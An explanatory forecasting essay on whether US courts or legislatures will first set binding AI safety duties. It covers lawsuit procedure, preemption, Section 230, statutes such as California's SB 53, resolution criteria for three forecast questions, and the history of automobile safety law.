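# Forecasting whether courts or legislatures will set binding AI safety duties first

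## How courts and legislatures create safety duties

AI safety duties legally require companies that build artificial intelligence to limit the harm their systems cause. Such a duty is binding if a court or an agency can punish or correct a breach of it, unlike a company's voluntary promise. Duties can come from judges and juries, who hold a company responsible for an injury after it has happened, or from a legislature, which passes a statute telling every company in a field what to do beforehand. The European Union relied mainly on legislation, with its AI Act of 2024. In the United States, families have sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, over several deaths, while Congress and the states work on AI bills. Which route will bind AI developers first, and when, depends largely on how each route works and where it tends to stall.

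### A lawsuit, from complaint to appeal

In a hypothetical case, a woman buys a small electric heater. One night it overheats, sets fire to the curtains and burns her hands. She wants the maker to pay, and she can argue her case in more than one way.

Negligence concerns how the maker behaved. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1220. Negligence*, a model instruction for California juries, would require her to prove that the company designed or made the heater, that it was careless in doing so, that she was harmed, and that the carelessness was a substantial factor in causing the harm. Her best evidence would be something like a test report showing that engineers had watched heaters overheat and that managers sold them anyway.

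Strict liability concerns the heater itself, and the maker's care is no defence. The council's *CACI No. 1201. Strict Liability* (2025) covers manufacturing defects. She only has to show that the heater had the defect when it left the company's hands and that the defect was a substantial factor in her injury, so one bad solder joint in ten thousand units is enough. If the heater was built as intended but its design was dangerous, she would allege a design defect. One California test, in *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025), is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, even when people misuse it in a foreseeable way. Drying socks on a heater is probably a foreseeable misuse. She could also argue that the box should have carried a warning.

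Lawyers call these rules product liability, and it is unsettled whether they apply to AI. Ayanian points out in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that courts have typically treated software as a service, not a product, and that negligence claims over a chatbot's words will probably depend on causation.

The heater suit begins with a complaint, in which the woman says what happened and what she wants from the court. According to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, a defendant in federal court generally has 21 days to answer. State courts follow much the same order but set their own deadlines. Before answering, the company may file a motion to dismiss. Because no facts have been tested yet, the judge assumes that her account is true and decides whether the law would give her a remedy. If the suit survives, it moves to discovery, in which each side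 hands over documents and lawyers question witnesses under oath. Companies in safety cases often dread this stage because the other side gets to read their internal emails and test results.

Either party can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that is available when the facts are not in real dispute and the law clearly favours one side. Most civil suits end by this stage. Judges dispose of some, and the parties settle many of the others, often on confidential terms. If the heater case does reach a federal jury, six to twelve jurors must agree unanimously, unless the parties arrange otherwise, that her claims are more likely true than not, a much lower standard than in criminal cases.

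The judge then enters judgment, which can include damages (money), an injunction (an order to do something or to stop doing it), or a declaration of the parties' rights. The burned woman would almost certainly get damages. The company would not have to redesign the heater, but keeping the old design would become expensive, and how expensive would depend on how many other buyers sue.

The losing side can usually appeal only at the end of a case. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had failed to get all the claims in a large group of lawsuits dismissed and tried to appeal at once. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the appeal in August 2026 because there was no final judgment to review. A federal trial judge can permit an early appeal, but Meta had requested one over another ruling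 in the litigation and failed to get it. In California's state courts, a party can petition the Court of Appeal before trial, though that court is free to refuse. A plaintiff whose whole suit is dismissed can appeal immediately, since nothing remains to try. So the quickest way to get an appeal ruling on a new legal question may be for the plaintiff to lose early.

### Whom a ruling binds

The appeal matters to a forecaster because nearly every decision before it binds only the parties. If the judge in the heater case refuses to dismiss, or a jury awards ten million dollars, that result binds the heater's maker but no other heater company. Wayne (2025), in *Which Court Is Binding?*, a Georgetown law school guide, writes that decisions of federal district courts, the trial level, never bind any other court. Robins Kaplan's *Because Someone Said So, That's Why* (2015) quotes federal appeals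 judges to the same effect about rulings on motions to dismiss. Other judges may find such a ruling persuasive, and other companies' lawyers certainly read it, but they don't have to follow it.

A federal appeals court's published opinion, by contrast, binds courts in its region. According to Judge Heytens of the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, once a panel there decides a legal issue in a published opinion, later panels and all the district courts below must follow it unless the Supreme Court or the full appeals court overturns it. A Fourth Circuit decision binds trial judges in North Carolina but not those in Ohio.

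State courts matter more here because negligence and product liability are mostly state law, and lower federal courts cannot bind state courts on that law. According to the Western Center on Law & Poverty's *Litigation Practice Tip October 2022* (2022), California's Court of Appeal does not publish the vast majority of its opinions, and lawyers generally may not cite unpublished ones in other cases. Our heater buyer could therefore win at trial and on appeal and still leave the next injured person with no precedent to rely on. A published opinion binds trial courts throughout California but not courts in Texas.

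### Suits by state attorneys general

Injured customers can sue a company, and so can a state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, who acts on the public's behalf. These suits are commonly brought under a consumer-protection statute that forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The state need not wait for a badly hurt person who can clearly show what caused the injury. It can seek penalties for each violation and, more importantly for safety, an injunction that changes how the company operates. These suits are also slow. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt* (2026) concerns a case against Meta that attorneys general filed in 2023 and that was due for trial in August 2026.

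Many government suits end in a consent judgment, also called a consent decree, in which the two sides negotiate terms and a judge enters them as a court order. The company usually admits nothing, but it may agree to change a product, submit to an outside monitor, or stop a practice for a number of years. If it breaks the terms, the state can return to the judge, who can punish the breach as contempt of court. An ordinary private settlement, by contrast, is a contract, often a payment in return for silence. A consent judgment therefore creates a binding duty without a trial or an appeal. It binds only the company that signed it and sets no precedent for competitors, although an attorney general who has obtained one will often show it to the next company they pursue.

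### From bill to enforceable duty

A statute starts as a bill that a member introduces in one chamber, which then sends it to a committee. The committee can hold hearings and rewrite the text, or never schedule a vote. Most bills never leave committee. A bill that does needs a majority of votes in the full chamber, and in the United States Senate it usually first needs 60 of the 100 senators to vote to end debate. The other chamber must then pass it too (every state except Nebraska has two chambers), and both must agree on the same text.

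Bargaining over a statute's wording can matter decades later. Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act protects websites from suits over what their users post. In the House bill, its clause on state law had one sentence, which covered state laws consistent with the section. Negotiators added a second sentence ruling out inconsistent state claims and described their changes as minor. According to the Ninth Circuit, Meta's 2026 appeal rested partly on what that added sentence meant.

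The president, or the governor in a state, then signs or vetoes the bill. Congress can override a veto by a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A signed law may not bind anyone for months or years, because legislatures commonly delay the effective date so that companies can prepare.

Some statutes state the whole duty in their text. Others leave the detail to an agency, which normally has to publish draft rules, take public comments and issue a final version that companies can challenge in court. The agency cannot make these rules without authority from the legislature. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) quotes the Supreme Court's rule that a federal agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it some. The statute also determines who enforces the duty: the agency, the attorney general, or injured people. If injured people can sue, the legislature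 has in effect given them a new way to bring claims in court.

A large advantage of a statute over a verdict is that it covers every company within its definitions from its effective date, even if nobody has been hurt. The heater buyer, by contrast, could not sue until the curtains caught fire.

### What can block the court route

A plaintiff with strong facts can still lose if federal law displaces the state law behind the claim. This displacement is called preemption, and it is possible because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer the displacement without explicit wording.

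The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in Monsanto v. Durnell shows how federal preemption can undo a jury verdict. John Durnell sued Monsanto in Missouri in 2019, blaming its weedkiller Roundup for his cancer. The jury rejected his negligence and defective-design claims but found Monsanto strictly liable for failure to warn and awarded him $1.25 million, Oyez reports. A state appeals court affirmed the verdict, but the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto 7 to 2. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that the federal pesticide statute bars such claims once the Environmental Protection Agency has registered a product and approved its label without a cancer warning. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that this left Durnell with no remedy, News From The States reports.

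The majority treats a jury's finding that a company should have warned as a state "requirement", much like a statute. The law firm Dechert expects this reasoning to apply to other products whose federal statutes have similar clauses, such as cosmetics and over-the-counter drugs. A legislature can therefore stop courts from setting duties, as well as set its own before they do. Drafts in Congress during 2026 would displace state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft that would do so for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) covers a Senate draft that would also create a federal duty of care. Whether a clause like that would also stop ordinary injury suits depends on its wording.

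Section 230 is a narrower obstacle. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) lists three requirements for the defence: the defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service", the claim must treat the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information, and someone else must have provided that information. A company that materially contributes to what makes the content unlawful loses the protection. Claims about a website's design have had mixed results. Failure-to-warn claims have done somewhat better because they do not depend on the company's role as publisher.

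Section 230 is hard to apply to chatbots because it is unclear who wrote the answer. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out two positions. One is that the company looks like the author because the program composes new sentences, sometimes with claims that appear nowhere in its training data. The other is that the program only responds to a user's prompt with patterns drawn from other people's text, rather like a search engine's autocomplete. The first position looks stronger for a long personal conversation than for a summary of search results, but courts had not settled the question by the end of 2023, and Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026) still described it as unclear in January 2026. Even a good Section 230 argument may not spare a company a trial. The Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal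 because it reads the section as a defence to liability, not a right to avoid being sued.

The First Amendment could limit safety duties set by either courts or legislatures. A company can argue that a chatbot's output is speech, and that a damages award or a statute penalising it is censorship. The Congressional Research Service notes that some scholars agree the output is protected. Protection is not absolute, though, and courts apply a stricter test to laws that single out speech for its content. Much may depend on whether a rule targets what the program expresses or how it functions. A duty to end a session after signs of crisis would probably be easier to defend than a ban on discussing a topic. A First Amendment defence also takes longer to resolve than a Section 230 defence, because the judge has to work out whether the particular speech is protected at all.

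### Why a forecast starts from past cases

Because bills and lawsuits can stall at many points, forecasters usually begin with a reference class, meaning a set of similar past cases, and its base rate, which is how often or how fast the event happened in those cases. For example, members of Congress introduced dozens of bills to amend Section 230 over three successive Congresses. Many must have looked promising to people who followed them closely, but the Congressional Research Service found that, by February 2024, none had become law since a 2018 statute on sex trafficking. Forecasters then adjust the base rate for the details of the present case. Suppose that 2 of 40 comparable bills passed, a base rate of 5%, and that a favourable committee vote is three times as common among bills that pass as among bills that fail. The odds for a bill with such a vote rise from 2 to 38 to 6 to 38, or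 about 14%, which is still well below an even chance. The weak point of this method is the choice of reference class, because people remember the industries that eventually came under safety duties, and a list drawn from memory will leave out the products that never did.

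## Defining the event to be forecast

Two people can agree on every fact about AI law in December 2026 and still disagree about whether courts or legislatures came first, because they count different events. One might say courts, because a Florida federal judge ruled in Garcia v. Character Technologies in 2025 that a mother could continue her suit over her son's death. The other might say legislatures, because since January 2026 California's SB 53 has required the largest AI companies to publish safety plans. Someone waiting for a law or verdict that makes chatbots reasonably safe would say that neither courts nor legislatures have produced one yet.

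Forecasting platforms, websites where people put probabilities on future events, have the writer of each question define in advance what will count. Metaculus' *Will a US court fine, or order a company to pay* (2025) is fairly specific. It covers only US courts, payments of at least $100 million, and disputes over data used to train a large AI model, and it has a closing date. Even so, people could argue over whether a judge who approves a class settlement has "ordered" the company to pay.

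Manifold's *Will the US establish a clear AI developer liability framework* has a loose criterion, which is whether the US creates a policy by 2028 that "clarifies" developers' liability for concrete harms. California's AB 316, which stops a company from pleading that its AI acted autonomously, does clarify liability in the ordinary sense, but one state may not count as "the US". Manifold's *Will an AI provider be sued due to the actions taken* accepted a settlement, a trial or any other resolution of a suit with some merit, so the market could resolve yes even if the company won before a jury. The two markets stood at 39% and 74%, but those prices aren't comparable as opinions about AI liability because they refer to different events.

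### Three duties and the events that could create them

A single question about "AI safety duties" would lump together obligations that arise in different ways, so the forecast needs three.

The disclosure question is whether a court or a legislature will be the first to require a frontier developer to publish or report safety information, or to follow its own published procedures. Frontier developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among them.

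The user-protection question is about the heater maker's duty to its customer, which is to take reasonable care in design and warnings so that the product does not injure people. It also covers companies that offer a chatbot built on someone else's model, since an injured user may well sue the company whose name is on the app.

The catastrophic-risk question is whether the law requires a frontier developer to reduce the risk of mass harm to a standard that the law itself sets. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) provides a usable threshold for mass harm: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.

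Each duty could arise through any of eight events, five in court and three in a legislature.

| Candidate event | Disclosure | User protection | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim survives a motion to dismiss | Judge lets a claim over hidden safety information proceed | Judge lets an injured user's claim proceed | Judge lets a claim over a mass-harm incident proceed |
| Jury verdict | Jury finds that the developer hid what it had to report | Jury finds carelessness or a defective design | Jury finds that carelessness led to the incident |
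| Final judgment | Court orders regular reports | Court awards damages or orders a redesign | Court awards damages or restricts a model |
| Published appellate decision | Appeals court upholds the order to report | Appeals court holds that developers owe users reasonable care | Appeals court holds that developers must guard the public against mass harm |
| Consent judgment | Developer agrees to report to a state | Developer agrees to change its chatbot | Developer agrees to a limit on risk |
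| Signature | Governor or president signs a reporting law | Governor or president signs a general duty of care | Governor or president signs a risk standard |
| Effective date | Developers must start reporting | Developers must start meeting the duty of care | Developers must start meeting the standard |
| First enforcement | State penalises a missing report | State or user wins a case under the statute | State penalises a developer that falls short |

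### Why judgments and effective dates count

A suit surviving a motion to dismiss is the earliest and weakest of the court events, since the company may still win. These rulings are also easy to misread, because a judge can refuse to halt a suit for reasons of timing or venue unrelated to duty. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* covers a killing that led to two suits, one in California state court. A forecaster would have to read the order to learn whether the judge decided anything about OpenAI's duty to the victim.

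The entry of judgment is a better event to forecast than the jury verdict, even though a verdict is public and dated and newspapers would probably treat the first one against a chatbot company as the turning point. A verdict doesn't order anybody to do anything until the judge enters judgment on it, and the judge can reduce it or set it aside first. Waiting for the judgment usually adds little delay.

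Published appellate decisions are the only court events on the list that bind other courts, which is a strong argument for choosing them. But they are slow and rare. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, write that tort claims often take several years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before then. A question that could be resolved only by an appellate decision might stay open long after several companies had paid damages and redesigned their products.

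Consent judgments fit the definition of a binding duty as well as anything on the list, because a judge can punish a company that breaks one. They may also come sooner than a contested judgment. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day in October 2026, two months after Meta's settlement with the states. The eight share counsel, and their complaints share long passages, which would make a joint settlement easier to negotiate.

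The court event is therefore the entry of a judgment by a trial court, whether contested or by consent. Private settlements don't count. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* reports that the parties in one of the leading chatbot death cases have told the court they settled in principle, on undisclosed terms. Outsiders can't tell whether the company promised to change its product or only paid. Excluding settlements makes the court route look slower than it feels to the companies paying them.

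For legislatures, the effective date is a better choice than the date of signing or first enforcement, because a breach has consequences once the law is in effect. Congress or a court can still block a signed law before it binds anyone. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are signed but not yet in force; The Paypers reported in November 2026 that both take effect at the start of 2027. Using first enforcement would exclude a law that every company obeyed, because it would never produce a penalty.

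A judgment can be overturned on appeal, as the Roundup verdict against Monsanto was, and a court can strike down a statute as unconstitutional. For this forecast, a judgment counts on the day it is issued and a statute on the day it is enacted, even if either is later overturned.

Courts and legislatures often act on the same case, so the forecast needs a rule for which one set the duty. When an injured user sues under a chatbot statute and wins, the court is enforcing a duty that the legislature wrote, so the duty counts for the legislature. The same holds when a court upholds an AI law. For example, a federal judge's refusal to block California's law on disclosing training data, described by White & Case, created no new duty. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress that would let people sue developers on product-liability principles, would count for the legislature from its effective date,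 even though courts would hear every suit.

General consumer-protection statutes are harder to classify. Texas relied on such laws when it sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The state alleges that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children. Legislators wrote these laws for commerce in general, and a judge would have to decide whether they require anything specific of a chatbot, so a judgment in such a case counts for the courts.

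### Whether negligence law has already settled the matter

A torts lawyer could object that AI developers already have a binding safety duty. Long before language models existed, negligence law required reasonable care from anyone whose activities foreseeably put others at risk of injury. Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, and van der Merwe and colleagues say that developers already have considerable exposure to liability. During the 2024 fight over an earlier California safety bill, Lawfare also pointed out that courts could hear negligence claims without waiting for legislators. SB 53 seems to rest on the same assumption. It leaves duties under other laws in place, and its findings say that collective safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care". On this view, a court that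 rules against OpenAI will only recognise a duty that already existed.

A forecast needs a public event with a date that anyone can check. The claim that negligence law has always covered systems like ChatGPT is mostly right as a statement of law, but no such date exists for when that coverage began, so forecasters can't compare it with the date a statute took effect.

The content of the duty is also unsettled. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts have not yet worked out how to formulate a frontier developer's duty of care or how to decide whether a company has breached it. OpenAI is contesting the duty's scope in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Ramakrishnan identifies categories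 of harm that the existing duty probably misses. If a developer's carelessness lets its AI sales agent defraud a customer, or lets a chatbot draw a child into sexual conversation that causes severe distress but no physical injury, standard negligence doctrine gives the victim no claim, because it rarely protects people from purely financial or emotional loss.

The objection is right that the choice of events favours legislatures. A statute counts from the day it takes effect, before anyone has broken it, while the common-law duty counts only once a court has applied it to a particular company. The two are treated differently because a company can read a statute and know roughly what it must do, whereas "reasonable care" for a chatbot stays vague until a court applies it. Readers who find this unconvincing can compare judgments with first enforcement instead, in which case SB 53 would not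 have resolved the disclosure question until California's attorney general won a penalty under it. The choice of events also favours courts in one way, since a judgment against one company counts as much as a statute that covers them all.

### Where the three questions stand in December 2026

Legislatures acted first on disclosure. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, took effect the following January, before any court had ordered a frontier developer to report on safety.

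Legislatures have also come first on a narrow set of rules for chatbots. According to White & Case, California's SB 243 and similar laws in Washington and Oregon mainly require operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI, put safeguards in place against output that could induce suicidal thoughts, and take extra precautions when they suspect that a user is a minor. The forecast still leaves the user-protection question open, because a company could meet all these requirements and release a chatbot that confidently gives an adult the wrong dose of a drug. A general duty of care would cover that mistake. This is the most debatable of the forecast's choices, because the laws are binding and protect users, so one could reasonably say that they settle the question.

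No chatbot injury case appears to have reached a judgment by early December 2026. The coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco were still being organised in August, when the judge appointed four co-lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

Neither courts nor legislatures have settled the catastrophic-risk question. A statute worded like California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Lawfare discussed, would settle it for legislatures. The bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Reasonable care is a flexible standard, but it would be a legal duty that a court could enforce against a company.

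What a court could do before a disaster is less clear. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say* takes up whether anyone can sue over an existential risk that has not yet materialised. Suing after a disaster has other obstacles. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms, and that a company cannot pay out more than it has. A consent judgment with a state is probably the most likely way for a court to impose this duty before a disaster.

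### A verdict about a car

In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver, using Autopilot, had bent down to look for his phone. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the trial judge has since upheld the verdict in Benavides v. Tesla. If driver assistance counts as AI, a court has punished an AI company over the safety of its product, and the user-protection question was settled before SB 243 took effect.

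The forecast should not exclude *Benavides v. Tesla* on the ground that the case created no duty. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) describes a brief urging the Eleventh Circuit to throw out the $243 million award and reject a "duty to adopt non-standard automotive features". Business groups evidently think the verdict could oblige carmakers to change their designs. The jury put most of the blame on the driver, as Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) mentions in arguing that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify $200 million in punitive damages. But a company that has to pay for a third of an accident has still breached a duty, so the resolution criteria should count any share of fault.

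The better reason to leave out the Tesla verdict is that a car is a physical product. Courts are usually reluctant to treat software as a product, but van der Merwe and colleagues note an exception for software that is part of a physical object. That exception covers Autopilot but not ChatGPT, so the verdict doesn't settle whether chatbots are products. The forecast covers only general-purpose AI, so a judgment would count if a general-purpose chatbot built into a dashboard talked a driver into something lethal.

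### A company's own safety framework

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write and publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then to comply with it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. This requirement resembles a catastrophic-risk duty, and may work like one for a company with a demanding framework. For example, if a company's framework rules out releasing a model above some danger threshold without certain safeguards, releasing it without them is now illegal.

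But the company decides what its framework promises. The Act lists subjects that the framework must address, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, outside assessment, and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable level of risk. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Two companies could therefore run very different risks and both comply. The legislature's stated intent is "to create more transparency", so it seems fair to classify the duty to follow one's own framework as a disclosure duty.

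If the law were instead counted as a catastrophic-risk duty, legislatures would have set such a duty first, as of January 2026, and only the question about user protection would remain to forecast. The classification would change if a later law required an agency to reject frameworks that did not meet a legal standard.

### Resolution criteria

The following terms apply to all three questions.

- "Frontier developer" means OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, their parents and successors, and any other company that publicly acknowledges that SB 53 covers it as a large frontier developer. SB 53 itself defines a frontier model by computing power (more than 10^26 operations in training), which outsiders often can't verify.
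- A court event occurs when a US federal or state trial court enters judgment against a covered company, after a contest or by consent. Any share of fault is enough. A consent judgment, or a judgment approving a class settlement, counts only if it contains a safety obligation that the court can enforce; payment alone is not enough. Default judgments, temporary orders, arbitration awards and private settlements do not count.
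- A legislative event occurs on the first day that a federal or state statute written for AI binds a covered company. Agency rules that carry out such a statute count. If a court blocks the statute before that day, it counts only once the block ends.
- Later reversal, repeal or preemption does not change a resolution. The date comes from the court docket or the official text of the statute.
- A question with neither event by December 31, 2030 resolves as "neither". Two events on the same day resolve as "both".

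The disclosure question is whether a court or a legislature will first require a frontier developer to publish or report safety information, or to follow its own published safety procedures. It resolved as "legislature" on January 1, 2026, under SB 53.

The user-protection question is whether a court or a legislature will be the first to hold a company that offers a general-purpose AI chatbot or agent to a general duty of reasonable care in design or warnings. The court event is a judgment for physical or psychological injury based on negligence, product liability or general consumer-protection law, or a consent judgment that requires safer design or warnings. Judgments solely about copyright, privacy, defamation or false advertising do not count, nor do judgments about driver-assistance systems. The legislative event is a statute that requires reasonable care or an equivalent general standard.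 Statutes that only list particular steps or remove a defence do not count. This question is still open.

The catastrophic-risk question is whether a court or a legislature will first require a frontier developer to reduce the risk of mass harm to a standard set by law. Mass harm means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. Reasonable care counts as a standard. A court could impose the requirement by holding a developer liable for such an incident because it failed to take reasonable care, or by issuing a judgment that limits the risk in advance. A duty only to publish a safety framework, follow it, or let auditors check compliance with it does not count. The question is still open.

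## Automobiles and tobacco: how long safety duties took

In 1916, about twenty years after Americans began buying cars, New York's highest court ruled that a carmaker owed a duty of care to people who had not bought directly from it. Congress did not set safety rules for cars until fifty years later. But Congress acted about two years before the courts on a second duty, to protect people once a crash has begun. A forecaster who uses cars as a guide to AI therefore has to decide which of the two duties an AI case resembles.

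### Cars: early laws for drivers

In 1896 a magazine for car enthusiasts promised that motor vehicles would end accidents caused by runaway horses. Three years later a car killed a New York businessman near Central Park, the first known death of its kind, according to *An Analysis of Industry Responses to Federal Regulations in Safety Requirements* (Bunch and Kubacki, 1978), a study for the US transport department.

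State legislatures reacted quickly, but they regulated drivers. Connecticut passed the first state law on cars on May 21, 1901, and it placed no duties on manufacturers. According to *Setting Speed Limits*, it capped speed at 12 miles an hour in cities and 15 elsewhere, and required drivers to stop if they met a frightened horse. The fine could reach $200, when an average car cost $920.

### MacPherson and the end of the direct-buyer rule

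Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick and hurt when a wooden wheel crumbled. Under the usual rule he could not sue Buick for carelessness, because he had bought the car from a dealer and had no contract with Buick. Lawyers call this the privity rule and usually trace it to Winterbottom v. Wright, an 1842 English case about a mail coach.

New York's courts had already made exceptions for a mislabelled poison, a painter's scaffold and a coffee urn that exploded in a restaurant. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, Judge Benjamin Cardozo (1916) drew a general rule from them. If a product is reasonably certain to endanger life when carelessly made, and its maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again, the maker must make it carefully. Buick's car met these conditions because it could go fifty miles an hour, had three seats and was sold to a dealer who meant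 to resell it. Cardozo observed that, under Buick's argument, the company owed a duty only to the dealer, who was almost certain not to drive the car.

The duty was fairly modest. Buick had bought the wheel from another company and should have put the parts through "ordinary and simple tests". Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented, pointing out that the same supplier had sent Buick eighty thousand wheels without one proving defective, and that MacPherson's car was going eight miles an hour.

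Cardozo's 1916 ruling in New York was not quite the first of its kind. He cited a Kentucky ruling against Olds Motor Works that reached the same conclusion, and a federal decision in favour of Cadillac that reached the opposite one. His ruling was not binding outside New York, but it proved unusually persuasive. *One Step Forward Two Steps Back* (2026), a law review article, quotes a standard textbook's statement that Cardozo "substantially abolished the privity rule" for negligence. Even so, the change took decades to reach some states. A federal appeals court dropped the rule for Indiana negligence cases in 1961, 45 years after Cardozo's ruling, and Indiana's own supreme court did so in 1964. The 1916 date therefore marks the first influential ruling, and courts in some states did not recognise the duty until much later.

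### Fifty years of blaming drivers

Between the world wars and afterward, carmakers argued that drivers were to blame for accidents, so manufacturers had no obligation to design cars with crashes in mind. Bunch and Kubacki write that the public, the highway safety movement and the courts all accepted this. A few doctors who treated the injured disagreed and began asking for cars that would hurt people less.

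General Motors set up a safety department in about 1950 and Chrysler in about 1952, and Ford appointed a safety engineer in 1955. Robert McNamara, then a senior manager at Ford, thought the government might step in if the industry did nothing. Congress held hearings in 1956 that eventually led to a law requiring safety devices on cars the federal government bought. Executives mostly believed that customers would not pay for safety.

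### Evans, the 1966 Act and Larsen

By the 1960s, carmakers had to build cars without hidden defects. It was unsettled whether they also had to consider what happened to occupants in a crash, and three decisions on this came within about two years.

The first ruling favoured the industry. Roy Evans died when another car struck the side of his 1961 Chevrolet station wagon, which had an X-shaped frame without side rails. His widow argued that General Motors should have foreseen such collisions. In April 1966 the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of her suit. Judge Knoch (1966), in *Evans v. General Motors Corporation*, reasoned that a car's intended purpose does not include colliding with things. He added that General Motors also knew people sometimes drove into lakes, yet nobody suggested that it had to fit pontoons. Requiring cars that were safe to crash,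 he wrote, would be "a legislative function".

In his dissent, Judge Roger Kiley mentioned that the Senate was then considering federal standards, but he did not think this excused the court from deciding the case.

The Senate was responding to traffic deaths, which the National Safety Council had put at 49,000 for 1965, and to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, a book published that November in which the consumer activist Ralph Nader accused carmakers of putting style ahead of safety. According to the University of Delaware's account, President Lyndon Johnson's allies introduced bills on March 2, 1966. Senator Abraham Ribicoff objected that the administration's version allowed the government to set standards but did not require it to, and the committee made them mandatory. The Senate passed the bill 76 to 0 in June, the House passed its version 371 to 0 in August, and Johnson signed the Act on September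 9. That was ten months after the book came out, which is very fast for a law opposed by what was then the country's largest private industry.

The U.S. *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* required the government to issue its first standards by January 31, 1967 and revised ones a year later. Its definition of safety covered both the risk of accidents and the risk of death or injury when "accidents do occur", so Congress had settled the point on which Evans's widow lost. A company could owe up to $1,000 for each non-complying vehicle, to a maximum of $400,000 for a related series of violations. States could keep their own standard on anything a federal standard covered only if the two were identical. Under another provision, which later proved very important, meeting a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law, the body of rules that judges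 develop case by case.

Erling Larsen's case then reached the Eighth Circuit. He had been driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision pushed the steering shaft back into his head. He claimed that the car's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. General Motors replied that it had no duty to make cars safer in collisions, and the trial judge agreed, leaving such standards to legislators.

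The appeals court reversed in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation*, where Judge Floyd Gibson (1968) called the company's idea of intended use "much too narrow and unrealistic". He reasoned that crashes are a statistically certain part of driving, and that between a quarter and two thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. A maker need not build a crash-proof car, but it must take reasonable care to limit the harm, and it would pay only for the added injury the bad design caused. General Motors also argued that such standards belonged under the new Act. Gibson read the common-law sentence as making the Act a supplement to negligence law.

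Several trial courts followed *Evans*, and the Seventh Circuit did not abandon it until 1977, in *Huff v. White Motor Corp.* For the nine years between *Larsen* and *Huff*, the same design could be lawful in Chicago and negligent in Minneapolis, at least until a state court ruled otherwise.

A suit over a chatbot that invents a drug dose resembles MacPherson's, because the error is comparable to a bad wheel on a car. Some AI suits look more like Larsen's. If a gunman or a person in crisis brings the danger to the conversation, the company can argue, as General Motors did, that its product did not cause the emergency and was not designed for that use. Courts took half a century to get from claims like MacPherson's to claims like Larsen's.

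Congress's two-year lead is measured from the Act's signing in 1966 to the appeals court's Larsen opinion in 1968. Under the criteria this forecast applies to AI, a standard counts from the day it binds a company, and The Auto Channel (2016), reprinting the federal road safety agency's timeline, dates the first standards to January 1, 1968. The Larsen opinion would not count, since it only sent the case back for trial. Congress still came first under these criteria, but the size of its lead depends on when a crash-design case first ended in a judgment against a carmaker.

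### What the first standards asked for

A statute that passes quickly may demand little. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a history of the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), note that Congress wanted the first standards to write existing practice into law. The agency later identified eighteen life-saving features covered by its standards. Manufacturers had introduced all eighteen voluntarily before the relevant standards were issued, and fourteen were already in at least half of new cars when those standards took effect.

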